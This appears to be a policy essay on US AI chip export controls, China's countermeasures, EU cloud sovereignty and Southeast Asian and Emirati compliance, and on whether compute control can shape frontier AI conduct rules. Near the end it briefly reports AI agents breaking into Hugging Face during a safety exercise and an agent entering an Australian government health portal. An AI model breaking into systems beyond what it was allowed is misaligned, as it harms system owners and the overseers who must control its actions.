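The case for selling China older chips depends largely on software. Developers have years of experience with CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, and every company that keeps using them is one fewer customer helping Huawei improve its own. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes software for Chinese chips as unstable, buggy and badly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. In Clayton and colleagues' model,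 selling China older chips would lower V°, the value of its alternative.

However, the sales take business from Huawei only if Huawei has chips left to sell. The Straits Times reports that Huawei raised the price of one Ascend chip by 60 percent because components were scarce. One of Huawei's chairmen said the company could not meet domestic demand and had no plans for large exports. An H200 sold to China now would therefore mostly add to the country's computing power rather than replace an Ascend.

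The proposed quantities were also large. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* opposed selling China 1.3 million of Nvidia's weaker H20 chips, which would have more than doubled its stock of them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Both organisations argue for tighter controls, but their objection does not depend on Huawei catching up; if anything, these sales would add more to China's computing power the further behind Huawei is.

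Beijing has also tried to stop companies from becoming dependent on foreign chips again. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia designed for China. In November, Reuters reported that state-funded data centres had to use Chinese AI chips, and that those less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips. Clayton and colleagues' model predicts that a government will act this way if it fears being cut off later.

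Nvidia's poor sales don't by themselves prove that Beijing rejected the chips. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter ending July 2025, Geopolitechs notes, but American licensing blocked them for most of that period. American conditions and Chinese reluctance probably both help explain why so few H200s arrived. Still, the strategy needs a willing buyer, and the Chinese government has shown it will give up some computing power to protect its own chipmakers.

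### Doing more with fewer chips

American control of chips would also matter less if developers needed fewer of them. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. The 95 percent confidence interval was roughly 5 to 14 months.

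A Chinese company can rent roughly 757 H100s without triggering the November 2026 rule on remote access. That cluster would need about 14 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But if algorithms keep improving, it will eventually need only a year to train a model as good as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Time to halve the computation needed | Share of today's computation needed after two years | When 757 H100s could do today's 10²⁶-operation job in a year |
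|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 4% | In 19 months |
| 8 months | 12.5% | In 31 months |
| 14 months | 30% | In 53 months |

To keep a fixed level of capability out of reach, BIS would have to lower its threshold repeatedly. It would soon be restricting the amounts of computing power that ordinary businesses use.

Better algorithms do not necessarily help the follower catch up, because the leader can use them too. Suppose that effective computation, meaning chips multiplied by efficiency, doubles every d months for both countries, and that the leader has R times as many equally good chips. If both use the same methods, the follower will be behind by

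lag = d × log₂R.

A huge advantage in chips can amount to a fairly short lead in time. If a frontier developer's computing power doubles every six months and its efficiency every eight, its effective computing power doubles about every 3.4 months. At that rate, a leader with five times as many chips as its rival is about 8 months ahead. Ten times as many chips give it a lead of about 11 months, and a hundred times as many give it about 23.

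The actual gap seems to be about this size. Goujon and colleagues report that American companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. Since 2023, Chinese models have been 3 to 14 months behind American ones on an index that combines more than 50 tests. The formula leaves out a lot, including smuggled chips, rented computing and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Distillation can make the follower look almost independent of American technology when it still needs the outputs of American models for training.

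Open-weight models spread these abilities further. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best of them were about four months behind the frontier. A chip embargo might keep a country from training the best model of 2026, but the country may be able to download an equally good one by 2027.

The four-month lag could grow, because it depends on what developers decide to publish as well as on how fast they can train. Goujon and colleagues point out that publishing weights brings in little money, and some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate a separate licence. The Chinese government may also become less willing to let companies publish models that could help hackers, and the United States could make distillation harder.

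Extra chips still seem to help a great deal at the frontier. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the largest American models used 800 billion parameters at a time, while Chinese developers were stuck at tens of billions because they lacked computing power. He had an interest in blaming chips for the gap, but Alibaba and Zhipu gave a similar explanation. A laboratory with fewer chips can also run fewer experiments, so it may find fewer algorithms that save computing power.

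### Is computing power the right thing to control?

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that American policy has confused a model's size with the danger it poses. Small specialised systems can be useful weapons. Ukraine's armed forces run models with only millions of parameters on processors about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Someone in China has compiled images to train software to recognise radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Researchers have shown that AI built for drug discovery can instead generate thousands of potentially lethal compounds.

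Gupta and Reddie also think the focus on computing power makes rules unstable. The government never defined exactly what it wanted to prevent, so officials could turn a security control into an argument about industrial competitiveness, as they did with the Diffusion Rule and the H200. They propose testing whether an AI system can do specific dangerous things, such as designing a new toxin or finding an unknown software flaw, and then setting the chip thresholds based on the results.

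Gupta and Reddie's examples show that an embargo on advanced chips cannot stop all military AI, but they do not show that frontier models are harmless or that developers can build them without many chips. DeepSeek-R1, which they cite as a success on chips that complied with export controls, still used Nvidia hardware. They acknowledge this limit and do not claim that computing power is irrelevant.

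Supporters of the controls emphasise the dangers of general-purpose models. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, argues that scale matters increasingly in frontier AI, because more computing power lets a developer train larger models and run more experiments. Anthropic's Mythos model is the best example for this side. According to Goujon and colleagues, Anthropic did not train it specifically on cybersecurity, but as its general abilities improved, it became able to find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Tests for specific dangers would have identified the problem, but probably only after Anthropic had trained the model.

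An international agreement based on chips could therefore cover models like Mythos but miss a drone's targeting software. A better definition of danger might make the agreement easier to defend, but I doubt a better definition would have prevented the H200 decision, because the administration wanted to sell those chips for commercial and strategic reasons.

### Forecasts of the gap

Most published forecasts show the United States keeping a large lead in chips until at least 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, predicts that Huawei would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028 even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made for it. Huawei hopes to make up for its old lithography machines by stacking circuits vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but Epoch AI does not expect Huawei's Ascend chips to use it until 2030.

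The Council on Foreign Relations, which wants to keep the controls, is more pessimistic about Huawei. It claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. That implies Huawei's starting output was less than half a percent of Nvidia's 2027 output, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of nearly 4 percent for 2026. The Council's conclusion that Huawei won't catch up by 2027 is much more reliable than its hundredfold calculation.

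American AI developers also have an interest in the answer. Anthropic told the US government in April 2025 that American dominance in AI depended on keeping the advantage in computing power and recommended stricter controls. It competes with Chinese developers and would benefit if they had fewer chips.

Huawei has the opposite interest, since it wants customers to see its chips as a safe long-term choice. In 2025 one of its executives claimed that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs. A year later Huawei was still raising prices because it could not make enough chips. It now promises to roughly double its chips' computing power with each generation until 2029, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia's chips to improve faster.

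Forecasts of China's total computing power differ even more. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that the market research company IDC expected it to reach 2,782 exaflops by 2028. That equals about 2.8 million H100s. The Institute for Progress, which favours controls, expects the equivalent of about 6 million by the end of 2027, not counting the chips China rents abroad. The two forecasts may measure different things, but a gap this wide makes it hard to say how much any new restriction would matter.

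Forecasts for the years after 2030 depend mostly on whether China learns to make EUV machines. One contributor to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives China a very serious chance of overtaking the United States in both computing power and frontier AI after 2030. The contributor thinks China might have EUV by then, while American data centres run short of electricity. Goujon and colleagues agree that China will have plenty of electricity in 2030, even for chips that use 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same work.

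## How do states respond to depending on a single supplier?

For the next few years, most governments that want frontier computing will have to get it from American companies or their customers. China has responded by restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs. The European Union is trying to build up its own cloud providers. Malaysia has promised to comply with the latest American rules, and the United Arab Emirates has aligned itself so closely with the United States that its leading AI company is supposed to become American.

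While there is only one good supplier, it is hard to tell whether a government follows the supplier's rules because it accepts them as legitimate or because it has nowhere else to buy. A government that believes in a rule will probably write it into its own law and enforce it before anyone makes a threat, while one that only lacks an alternative will tend to do what the latest threat requires.

### China: restrictions as things to trade

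On September 29, 2025, BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign company they owned at least half of. Ten days later, China greatly expanded its controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in cars, electronics and weapons. The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026) reports that China added five elements and announced that foreign producers using Chinese materials would also have to follow Chinese rules. That requirement closely resembles the American foreign direct product rule, but relies on China's control of rare earths.

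Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and China suspended the October controls in exchange, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025). The Affiliates Rule was to return automatically after the year, and BIS could restore it sooner by publishing a short notice.

The two governments also described the deal differently. The White House claimed in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on critical minerals. But Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), points out that China's general licensing requirements remain and that it still bans exports to American military users.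 The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025) notes that several informal deals had already collapsed that year because the two sides disagreed about what the terms were.

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension of the US-China trade truce to January 10, 2027. Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року* reports that, according to the US trade representative, Washington had considered three to six months and Beijing had wanted a longer period of stability.

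Press accounts give different end dates partly because China paused two sets of controls separately. The pause on the October 2025 rare-earth controls now ends on January 10, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). China also suspended its December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) confirms that this suspension, due to end on November 27, 2026, now runs to January 27, 2027. The American Affiliates Rule was expected to stay suspended until January 10, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), though BIS had not yet published a formal notice.

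| Restriction | Imposed by | Suspended until | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth controls of October 2025 | China | January 10, 2027 | Reuters |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | China | January 27, 2027 | Xinhua |
| Ban on exports to American military users | China | Not suspended | Voice of America |
| Affiliates Rule | United States | January 10, 2027, as announced | Mondaq |

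When both sides hold a chokepoint, each can use its restrictions as bargaining chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American officials think the Affiliates Rule is worth 20 units to national security, while China's rare-earth controls do the United States 50 units of harm. They gain 30 by suspending the rule if China suspends its controls. If the Affiliates Rule does China 30 units of harm and its own controls are worth only 5 to it, apart from their bargaining value, China gains 25 from the same swap, so both accept. This swap can happen whether or not the Affiliates Rule was a good idea. Each side might also want more restrictions to trade next time, including ones that are otherwise worth nothing to it, because it loses least by giving those up.

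If American factories ran short of magnets, the US government might waive an AI testing requirement to get them, just as it suspended the Affiliates Rule. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to enforce AI safety rules by threatening to withhold chips.

The US has not bargained away every rule, though. The Diplomat reports that, according to the US trade representative, Trump and Xi did not specifically discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Busan. The ban on selling those chips to China has remained in place during the truce. The truce has also lasted more than a year, longer than many people expected. Trump said in Busan that the two countries would renegotiate the deal every year.

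China's leverage will also shrink if other countries learn to do without its minerals. Wu Xinbo, a former adviser to China's foreign ministry, was relaxed about the short extension because he was sure that the United States could not replace Chinese rare earths within two months, according to Finance.ua. He is surely right about two months, but the answer could be different over ten years. Trump has been promoting deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce their reliance on any single supplier of critical minerals. Beijing therefore has the same problem with minerals that Washington has with chips, because each threat to withhold them gives customers a reason to find other suppliers.

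### Punishing companies that obey American rules

In April 2026 China issued two regulations that could make the American controls harder to enforce abroad. The first lets Chinese authorities investigate and act against foreign governments and companies whose "discriminatory measures" damage China's supply chains. The second targets what China calls improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, meaning foreign laws that reach too far beyond the country that made them.

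Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* explains how the second one works. Once a department of the State Council, China's cabinet, decides that a foreign measure is improper, nobody may implement it or help others do so. The authorities can put foreigners who break this rule on a "Malicious Entity List", freeze their assets in China, fine them and stop them from trading with Chinese companies. A Chinese company that suffers losses can also sue them in a Chinese court.

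Suppose Beijing applied this regulation to the American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips. A Malaysian data-centre company that dropped a Chinese customer to keep receiving Nvidia chips could lose its Chinese business and any assets it held in China. If it kept the customer, it could lose the chips. DayOne would be particularly exposed, since it gets more than two-thirds of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance.

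China's new decrees mostly organise and expand legal tools it has developed since 2020, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026). In May 2026 the commerce ministry used some of the older tools to order Chinese citizens and companies not to comply with American sanctions on five Chinese oil refiners, which Washington accused of involvement in the Iranian oil trade. That order applied to Chinese parties, so it is only weak evidence that Beijing would punish a Malaysian or European company. The uncertainty may still help Beijing, because a company that cannot tell what is forbidden may decide to be careful. The European Chamber of Commerce in China complained about the regulation's "broad scope, vague language and wide discretion", according to South China Morning Post's *How China reinforcing its legal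 shield against foreign pressure*.

China also kept using its control of mineral supplies as leverage during the truce. In January 2026 it began restricting heavy rare earths and magnets going to Japanese companies, and in February it banned exports of goods with military uses to 20 Japanese organisations. China has shown that it can punish an American ally over a disagreement. This dispute was not about chip controls, but Washington needs Japan's help with those controls because Japan makes some of the equipment they cover.

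### China's threats of November 2026

The Chinese government does not accept the American chip rules as legitimate. A foreign ministry spokesman called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The objection is less convincing because China had tried to regulate foreign rare-earth producers a year earlier. Beijing seems to object to being the target at least as much as to the method.

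The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that on November 17 China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. The American rule took effect two days later. On November 24, China extended its suspension of the gallium ban.

The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, thinks Beijing has a good reason not to reimpose its rare-earth controls, because doing so would break the truce. Chinese officials believe a divided US administration produced the latest US controls, so they want to preserve their relationship with Trump, whom she calls "Xi's best option".

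China's restraint therefore depends heavily on one man. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, and one analyst expects them to push the administration towards stricter chip controls. The new Congress takes office in January, when both Chinese suspensions expire. If China renews them after another round of American controls, that will be fairly good evidence that it values the truce itself and isn't just waiting for a better moment.

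### The European Union: paying for an alternative

The EU is trying to reduce its dependence on American suppliers without breaking with them. On June 3, 2026, the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had recommended such a law in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. The European Parliament's briefing cites a definition of digital sovereignty from the Commission's researchers, under which Europe would gain strategic independence while "remaining open and connected to global networks".

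The main tool is public procurement, the buying that governments do. Public bodies would assess the risks of the cloud services they use, and the proposal sets four "assurance levels" for how independent of foreign control a service must be. Irion's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), which she wrote with Zuzanna Warso for the think tank Open Future, finds large gaps in these levels:

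- About 70 percent of public-sector activities would be at level 1, where the proposal's main risk criteria effectively do not apply.
- Level 2 leaves room for "sovereign cloud" arrangements that involve American hyperscalers.
- Level 3 generally excludes providers under foreign control, but the Commission could later recognise a foreign country as an "associated" one and let its companies in.

Irion and Warso conclude that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to reduce reliance on a few foreign providers. They also worry that the levels will work as a ceiling, so a ministry might not be allowed to ask for more independence than its level requires. Open Future wants governments to buy open-source European software, so it was bound to find this proposal timid, but the description of the gaps is useful even to someone who doesn't share that goal.

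The proposal's most important gap for AI is that its sovereignty assessment leaves out hardware. A European company could meet the requirements while running its whole service on Nvidia chips. It would be safer from an American order to cut off a customer, which Europeans suspected when the International Criminal Court's prosecutor lost his Microsoft email, but not from BIS restricting the next shipment of chips.

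American providers are trying to partly address concerns about dependence. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud stores data only in Europe and keeps it separate from the company's other regions. But the US Cloud Act lets American investigators demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad, according to ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*. The article also cites Gartner's estimate that a fifth of European workloads are moving to local clouds, so some shift away from American providers will happen whatever the EU decides.

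### What the European hedge would cost

The Commission's upper estimate of the cost is €18 billion. A study by the think tank ECIPE puts it at €115 billion over ten years. The trade body CCIA Europe paid for the study, and its members include Amazon, Google and Meta, which would lose business under the law.

Much of the disagreement is about how far the law will eventually reach. As much as €80 billion of ECIPE's €115 billion estimate consists of costs to private companies, which would have to redesign software they had built for American clouds. Without those costs, about €35 billion remains, which is roughly twice the Commission's figure but much closer to it. CCIA Europe's main worry is Article 31, which would allow the Commission to extend the restrictions from public bodies to industries such as banking, energy and healthcare. ECIPE's full estimate is therefore best read as the cost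 of a much broader law than the one that would apply at first.

Whether either price is worth paying depends on how likely a cutoff is and how much damage it would do. For illustration, suppose that losing American cloud services would cost Europe €200 billion and that the new law would prevent all of that damage. Spread over ten years, the Commission's estimate comes to €1.8 billion a year, and the law pays for itself if the annual chance of a cutoff is above

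1.8 / 200 = 0.9 percent.

With ECIPE's estimate, the law costs €11.5 billion a year and is worth it only if the chance of a cutoff is above 5.75 percent. If the law prevented only half the damage, because European clouds would still need American chips, both thresholds would double, from 0.9 to 1.8 percent and from 5.75 to 11.5 percent. A government could reasonably think the true risk lies between these numbers, so how much damage the law prevents matters about as much as its cost. The calculation ignores that the law might also make a cutoff less likely by making the threat less frightening.

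On the whole, European governments share at least part of the aim of American chip rules. The Dutch ban on sending EUV machines to China is a Dutch decision, and the EU has put chipmaking equipment on its own control list. European governments distrust American discretion over services they cannot replace, not the chip rules themselves, so softer rules from Washington would do little to reduce that distrust.

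### Southeast Asia: complying without endorsing

Four of the five countries that the November rule singles out for new licences are in Southeast Asia. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, responded on November 25 with "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The government has promised to tell data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve the companies that BIS blacklisted that month. It is also negotiating with Washington over the rule. BIS had described three of the blacklisted companies as Malaysian, but the government found that only two were.

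Malaysia has a lot to lose because data centres and cloud services accounted for RM123.5 billion (about S$39 billion) of the RM350.4 billion of investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Some of this business depends on Chinese demand. Alibaba Cloud has six data centres in the country, and the Institute for Progress estimates that about three-quarters of the computing power China rents abroad is in Southeast Asia (UA.News, *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*).

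Yet the cost of complying seems fairly low so far. The Malaysian bank CIMB calculated that, in its worst-case scenario, the rule could reduce the country's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That scenario assumes that data-centre operations are disrupted for six months and a quarter of current construction is postponed. The economy grew by 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Amir added that Western companies run most of the large cloud data centres in Malaysia, mainly for their own needs, and American ones are exempt from the new country licences. Malaysia can keep most of a booming industry by giving up some Chinese tenants, so its government has a reason to comply even if it considers the rule unfair.

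CIMB's calculation covers only a temporary disruption. If BIS rejected most licence applications for years, new projects might go to other countries, and Malaysia might respond differently.

Singapore has been more careful in its wording. A spokesperson said the government disapproves of businesses that exploit their Singapore connection to get around foreign laws, according to Ang's *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (2026). This commits the government to protecting Singapore's reputation but doesn't endorse the American law. In an April 2025 advisory to traders, *Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies* (2025), Singapore Customs described other countries' chip controls as "unilateral" and contrasted them with Singapore's own, which follow the major multilateral agreements. It also promised to support legitimate companies'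 "continued access to leading edge technology", according to WorldECR (2025).

Singapore's police are investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the smuggling scandal, over suspected false declarations, which are an offence under Singapore's own law. Singapore can therefore help American investigators a great deal without taking on the job of enforcing American export policy. Its law against lying to customs would also remain in force after the American controls ended, whereas help given only to preserve access to chips might stop.

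Other governments in the region reacted similarly. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said the country did not want to become a hub for passing American goods on to China and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking its companies about the effects.

There is some evidence that Indonesia and Malaysia cooperated before the November rule. Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in 2026 and found server racks with no chips in them. Malaysia said on November 13, three days before BIS released the rule's text, that it was checking whether anyone had re-exported imported chips. But the Indonesian raid followed a request from the FBI, and the Malaysian checks came after days of headlines about Megaspeed. Both governments may have acted because they feared something like the November rule. Now that BIS has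 threatened to punish countries that tolerate evasion, it will be even harder to tell whether a government is cooperating willingly or trying to avoid punishment.

### The United Arab Emirates: becoming an insider

The UAE has gone furthest in accepting American terms. On July 10, 2026, BIS removed it from two groups of countries that face extra restrictions because of concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons. It moved the UAE to a group of mostly close American allies, although the UAE belongs to none of the four main multilateral export-control regimes (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*).

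Emirati government agencies can now receive advanced AI chips without a licence. The same exemption covers eight American technology companies operating in the country, including Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, and two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence or an individual approval. The US Bureau of Industry and Security also intends to look favourably on applications involving the Emirati company MGX.

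In return, the UAE has committed to effective export controls, and an American export control officer works there with the local authorities. G42 and Core42 face a harder condition, because their approval expires on April 6, 2027, and they have to become American companies by then or apply again. G42 had already reportedly given up its Chinese investments and Huawei equipment to get American components. If G42 becomes American, the United States will be able to regulate it directly instead of having to persuade a foreign company to follow its rules.

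BIS also mentions that Emirati investment in the United States exceeds $1 trillion, and that the UAE helped American forces in a recent military operation. In a May 2025 agreement with the United States, the UAE agreed to finance American data centres at least as large as the ones it builds at home. Few other countries could offer anything similar.

It is hard to say how much of this is real agreement. BIS calls the UAE a regional leader in export controls, but in a document that has to justify a large concession. The UAE does have some reason to want working controls, since a trading hub known for smuggling loses business. Still, the arrangement looks mostly like an exchange in which the UAE gave up Chinese partners and some control over its main AI company for chips. BIS made the change without advance notice or public comment and could reverse it the same way. If it did, the UAE would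 have fewer alternatives than it had in 2023.

### Pax Silica and the American AI Exports Program

The United States has also invited other countries to align with it. In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica with a declaration on cooperation across the whole AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were among the first to sign, and the UAE joined in January 2026. The declaration is a political statement and creates no binding duties.

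The American AI Exports Program comes from an executive order that Trump signed in July 2025. It invites groups of American companies to offer foreign customers complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, and it directs federal agencies to help with loans and diplomacy. Such a package can be very attractive to a country with no AI industry. It also makes switching suppliers harder, because the customer would have to replace the models and software as well as the chips.

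Singapore's experience suggests that joining Pax Silica brings limited protection. Singapore signed the declaration in December 2025, and eleven months later BIS listed it among five countries with a higher risk of diversion. BIS may well have been right about the risk, since Megaspeed is based there. But a government considering whether to join will notice that signing did not secure Singapore's access to chips, whereas the UAE, with its investments and military cooperation, obtained licence-free access for named organisations. Countries have got better deals by bargaining with Washington individually, which is a poor way to build common rules.

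### Can dependence benefit both sides?

Depending on foreign suppliers can benefit a country. Malaysia could not afford to make a competitive AI chip. By relying on American suppliers, it has gained a large data-centre industry and record exports, while American companies have gained sites in Johor with fairly cheap electricity and good undersea cables. If every country tried to build its own chips and clouds, most would pay far more for worse products.

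Interdependence can also discourage abuse. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule because it needed rare earths, and Beijing probably held back in November because a new trade war would hurt China as well. Malaysia cannot make a comparable threat. Its best protection is that Microsoft and other American companies have data centres there and would lose money if Washington cut the country off.

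The November rule weakens that protection for Malaysian companies, because its exemption for American-owned recipients lets the US government restrict Malaysian companies without hurting Microsoft. The exemption also gives investors a reason to prefer American-owned data centres. The industry could keep growing while Malaysians own less of it, and the remaining local owners would have fewer influential allies in Washington.

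A country can keep the benefits of depending on a supplier and reduce the risk by duplicating only what it most needs. The two sides of Europe's cloud dispute partly agree on this. CCIA Europe would limit the sovereignty requirements to sensitive work with a demonstrated risk to public order. Irion and Warso want public bodies to use several providers by default, which would keep European companies in business without requiring anyone to give up American clouds entirely.

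## Can control of computing yield rules on how frontier models are developed?

The United Arab Emirates gave up Chinese partners to get American chips, and Malaysia has promised to turn away blacklisted tenants. As far as is publicly known, neither country had to promise that anyone would test AI models for dangerous abilities, report accidents or limit the size of training runs. The rules that now govern how AI is developed did not come from control of computing, and nobody has yet enforced one through the chip supply chain.

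### What chip deals have required

American terms for chip exports have mostly covered security, customers and export enforcement. Under the H200 rule, laboratories test only the chips, and the AI Diffusion Rule's conditions dealt with theft and diversion. None of the published terms includes the AI incident reports that Winter-Levy suggested requesting.

BIS generally keeps individual licences confidential, so one could contain a testing condition that outsiders have never seen, but a secret condition on one buyer would not be a common standard.

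Export law is also poorly suited to governing how frontier models are trained, because it does not reach most of the leading developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google need no export licence to train on chips inside the United States. Most foreign buyers do not train frontier models, so a testing requirement in a licence for exports to Malaysia, for example, would rarely apply. Chinese laboratories do train them, but Washington has mostly tried to limit how much computing power they get rather than regulate how they use it. Since President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the federal government has had no binding rule on frontier training that it could ask other countries to match.

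### Where existing conduct rules came from

In May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish how they would assess severe risks and what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The signatories included Zhipu of China and G42 as well as OpenAI and Google, so the commitments covered companies on both sides of American chip restrictions. But nobody can fine a company for breaking the commitments, and each company sets its own limits.

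The EU AI Act, which is binding, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), by Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, lists the extra duties that follow, including assessing and reducing those risks and reporting serious incidents. Developers anywhere in the world must comply if they offer such a model in the EU.

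The EU has only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The AI Act relies instead on access to a market of some 450 million potential customers. The EU is also home to ASML, but the Act does not threaten to withhold lithography machines from anyone. The EU would keep its market even if Huawei's chips became as good as Nvidia's, so market access is a more lasting basis for a conduct rule than a lead in chips.

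Relying on market access leaves gaps in the EU's AI Act. A developer can choose not to sell in Europe, and the Act's duties may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, however capable it is. Market access also gives the EU no leverage over a military laboratory that sells nothing.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 has even less legal force. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nvidia's signature could have mattered a great deal if the company had promised to sell chips only to developers with an auditor, but nothing in the reports suggests it did.

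| Rule | What it asks of developers | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Report the largest training runs and share test results | American authority over American companies |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Publish risk limits and stop if a model would exceed them | Reputation |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Access to the European market, backed by fines |
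| White House accord (2026) | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee | Voluntary |

The executive order and the EU Act both use an amount of computation to decide which models deserve attention, but regulators rely on developers to report that amount. Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States and Britain had set up an independent technical way to check the figures or confirm that developers had disclosed every relevant run. Hardware could therefore be more useful for checking compliance with conduct rules than for forcing countries to accept them. The EU's rule would be stronger if a regulator could compare developers' reports with data-centre records, and this would not require threatening to cut off anyone's chips.

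### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have started to talk about conduct, but separately from their dispute over chips. On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The discussion did not include chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

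The two governments agreed on an incident channel later that week, during President Xi's state visit. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) adds that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. The White House set no date for the channel to start. It also did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026).

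The channel might be used for incidents like two recent ones. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health portal. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo suggests that a similar break-in on the other country's networks would likely prompt a government to use the channel. He points out that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

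The channel would therefore depend on a domestic rule governing developers' conduct. The EU already has a version of this in its AI Act, which requires developers to report serious incidents. If the United States and China adopted similar requirements to make the channel work, the talks would have produced a common rule without anyone threatening to withhold chips.

Accounts differ on whether the first US-China dialogue on AI has taken place. China's commerce ministry said on September 24 that the two sides had held it during that month's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* called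 the November talks inaugural. Taiwan's United Daily News (2026) reported that He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Bessent had chaired the September session and that the next would be on November 27. It is unclear whether that meeting took place.

The November agenda came close to covering how frontier models are developed. Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods would not oblige either country to use them, but if both measured danger in the same way, they could more easily agree on a limit later.

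Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026)). In the Chinese account, as reported by Rediff (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. That account does not mention military decisions. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the agreement Bessent described would go considerably further. But it concerns how armies use AI and would not affect how laboratories train models.

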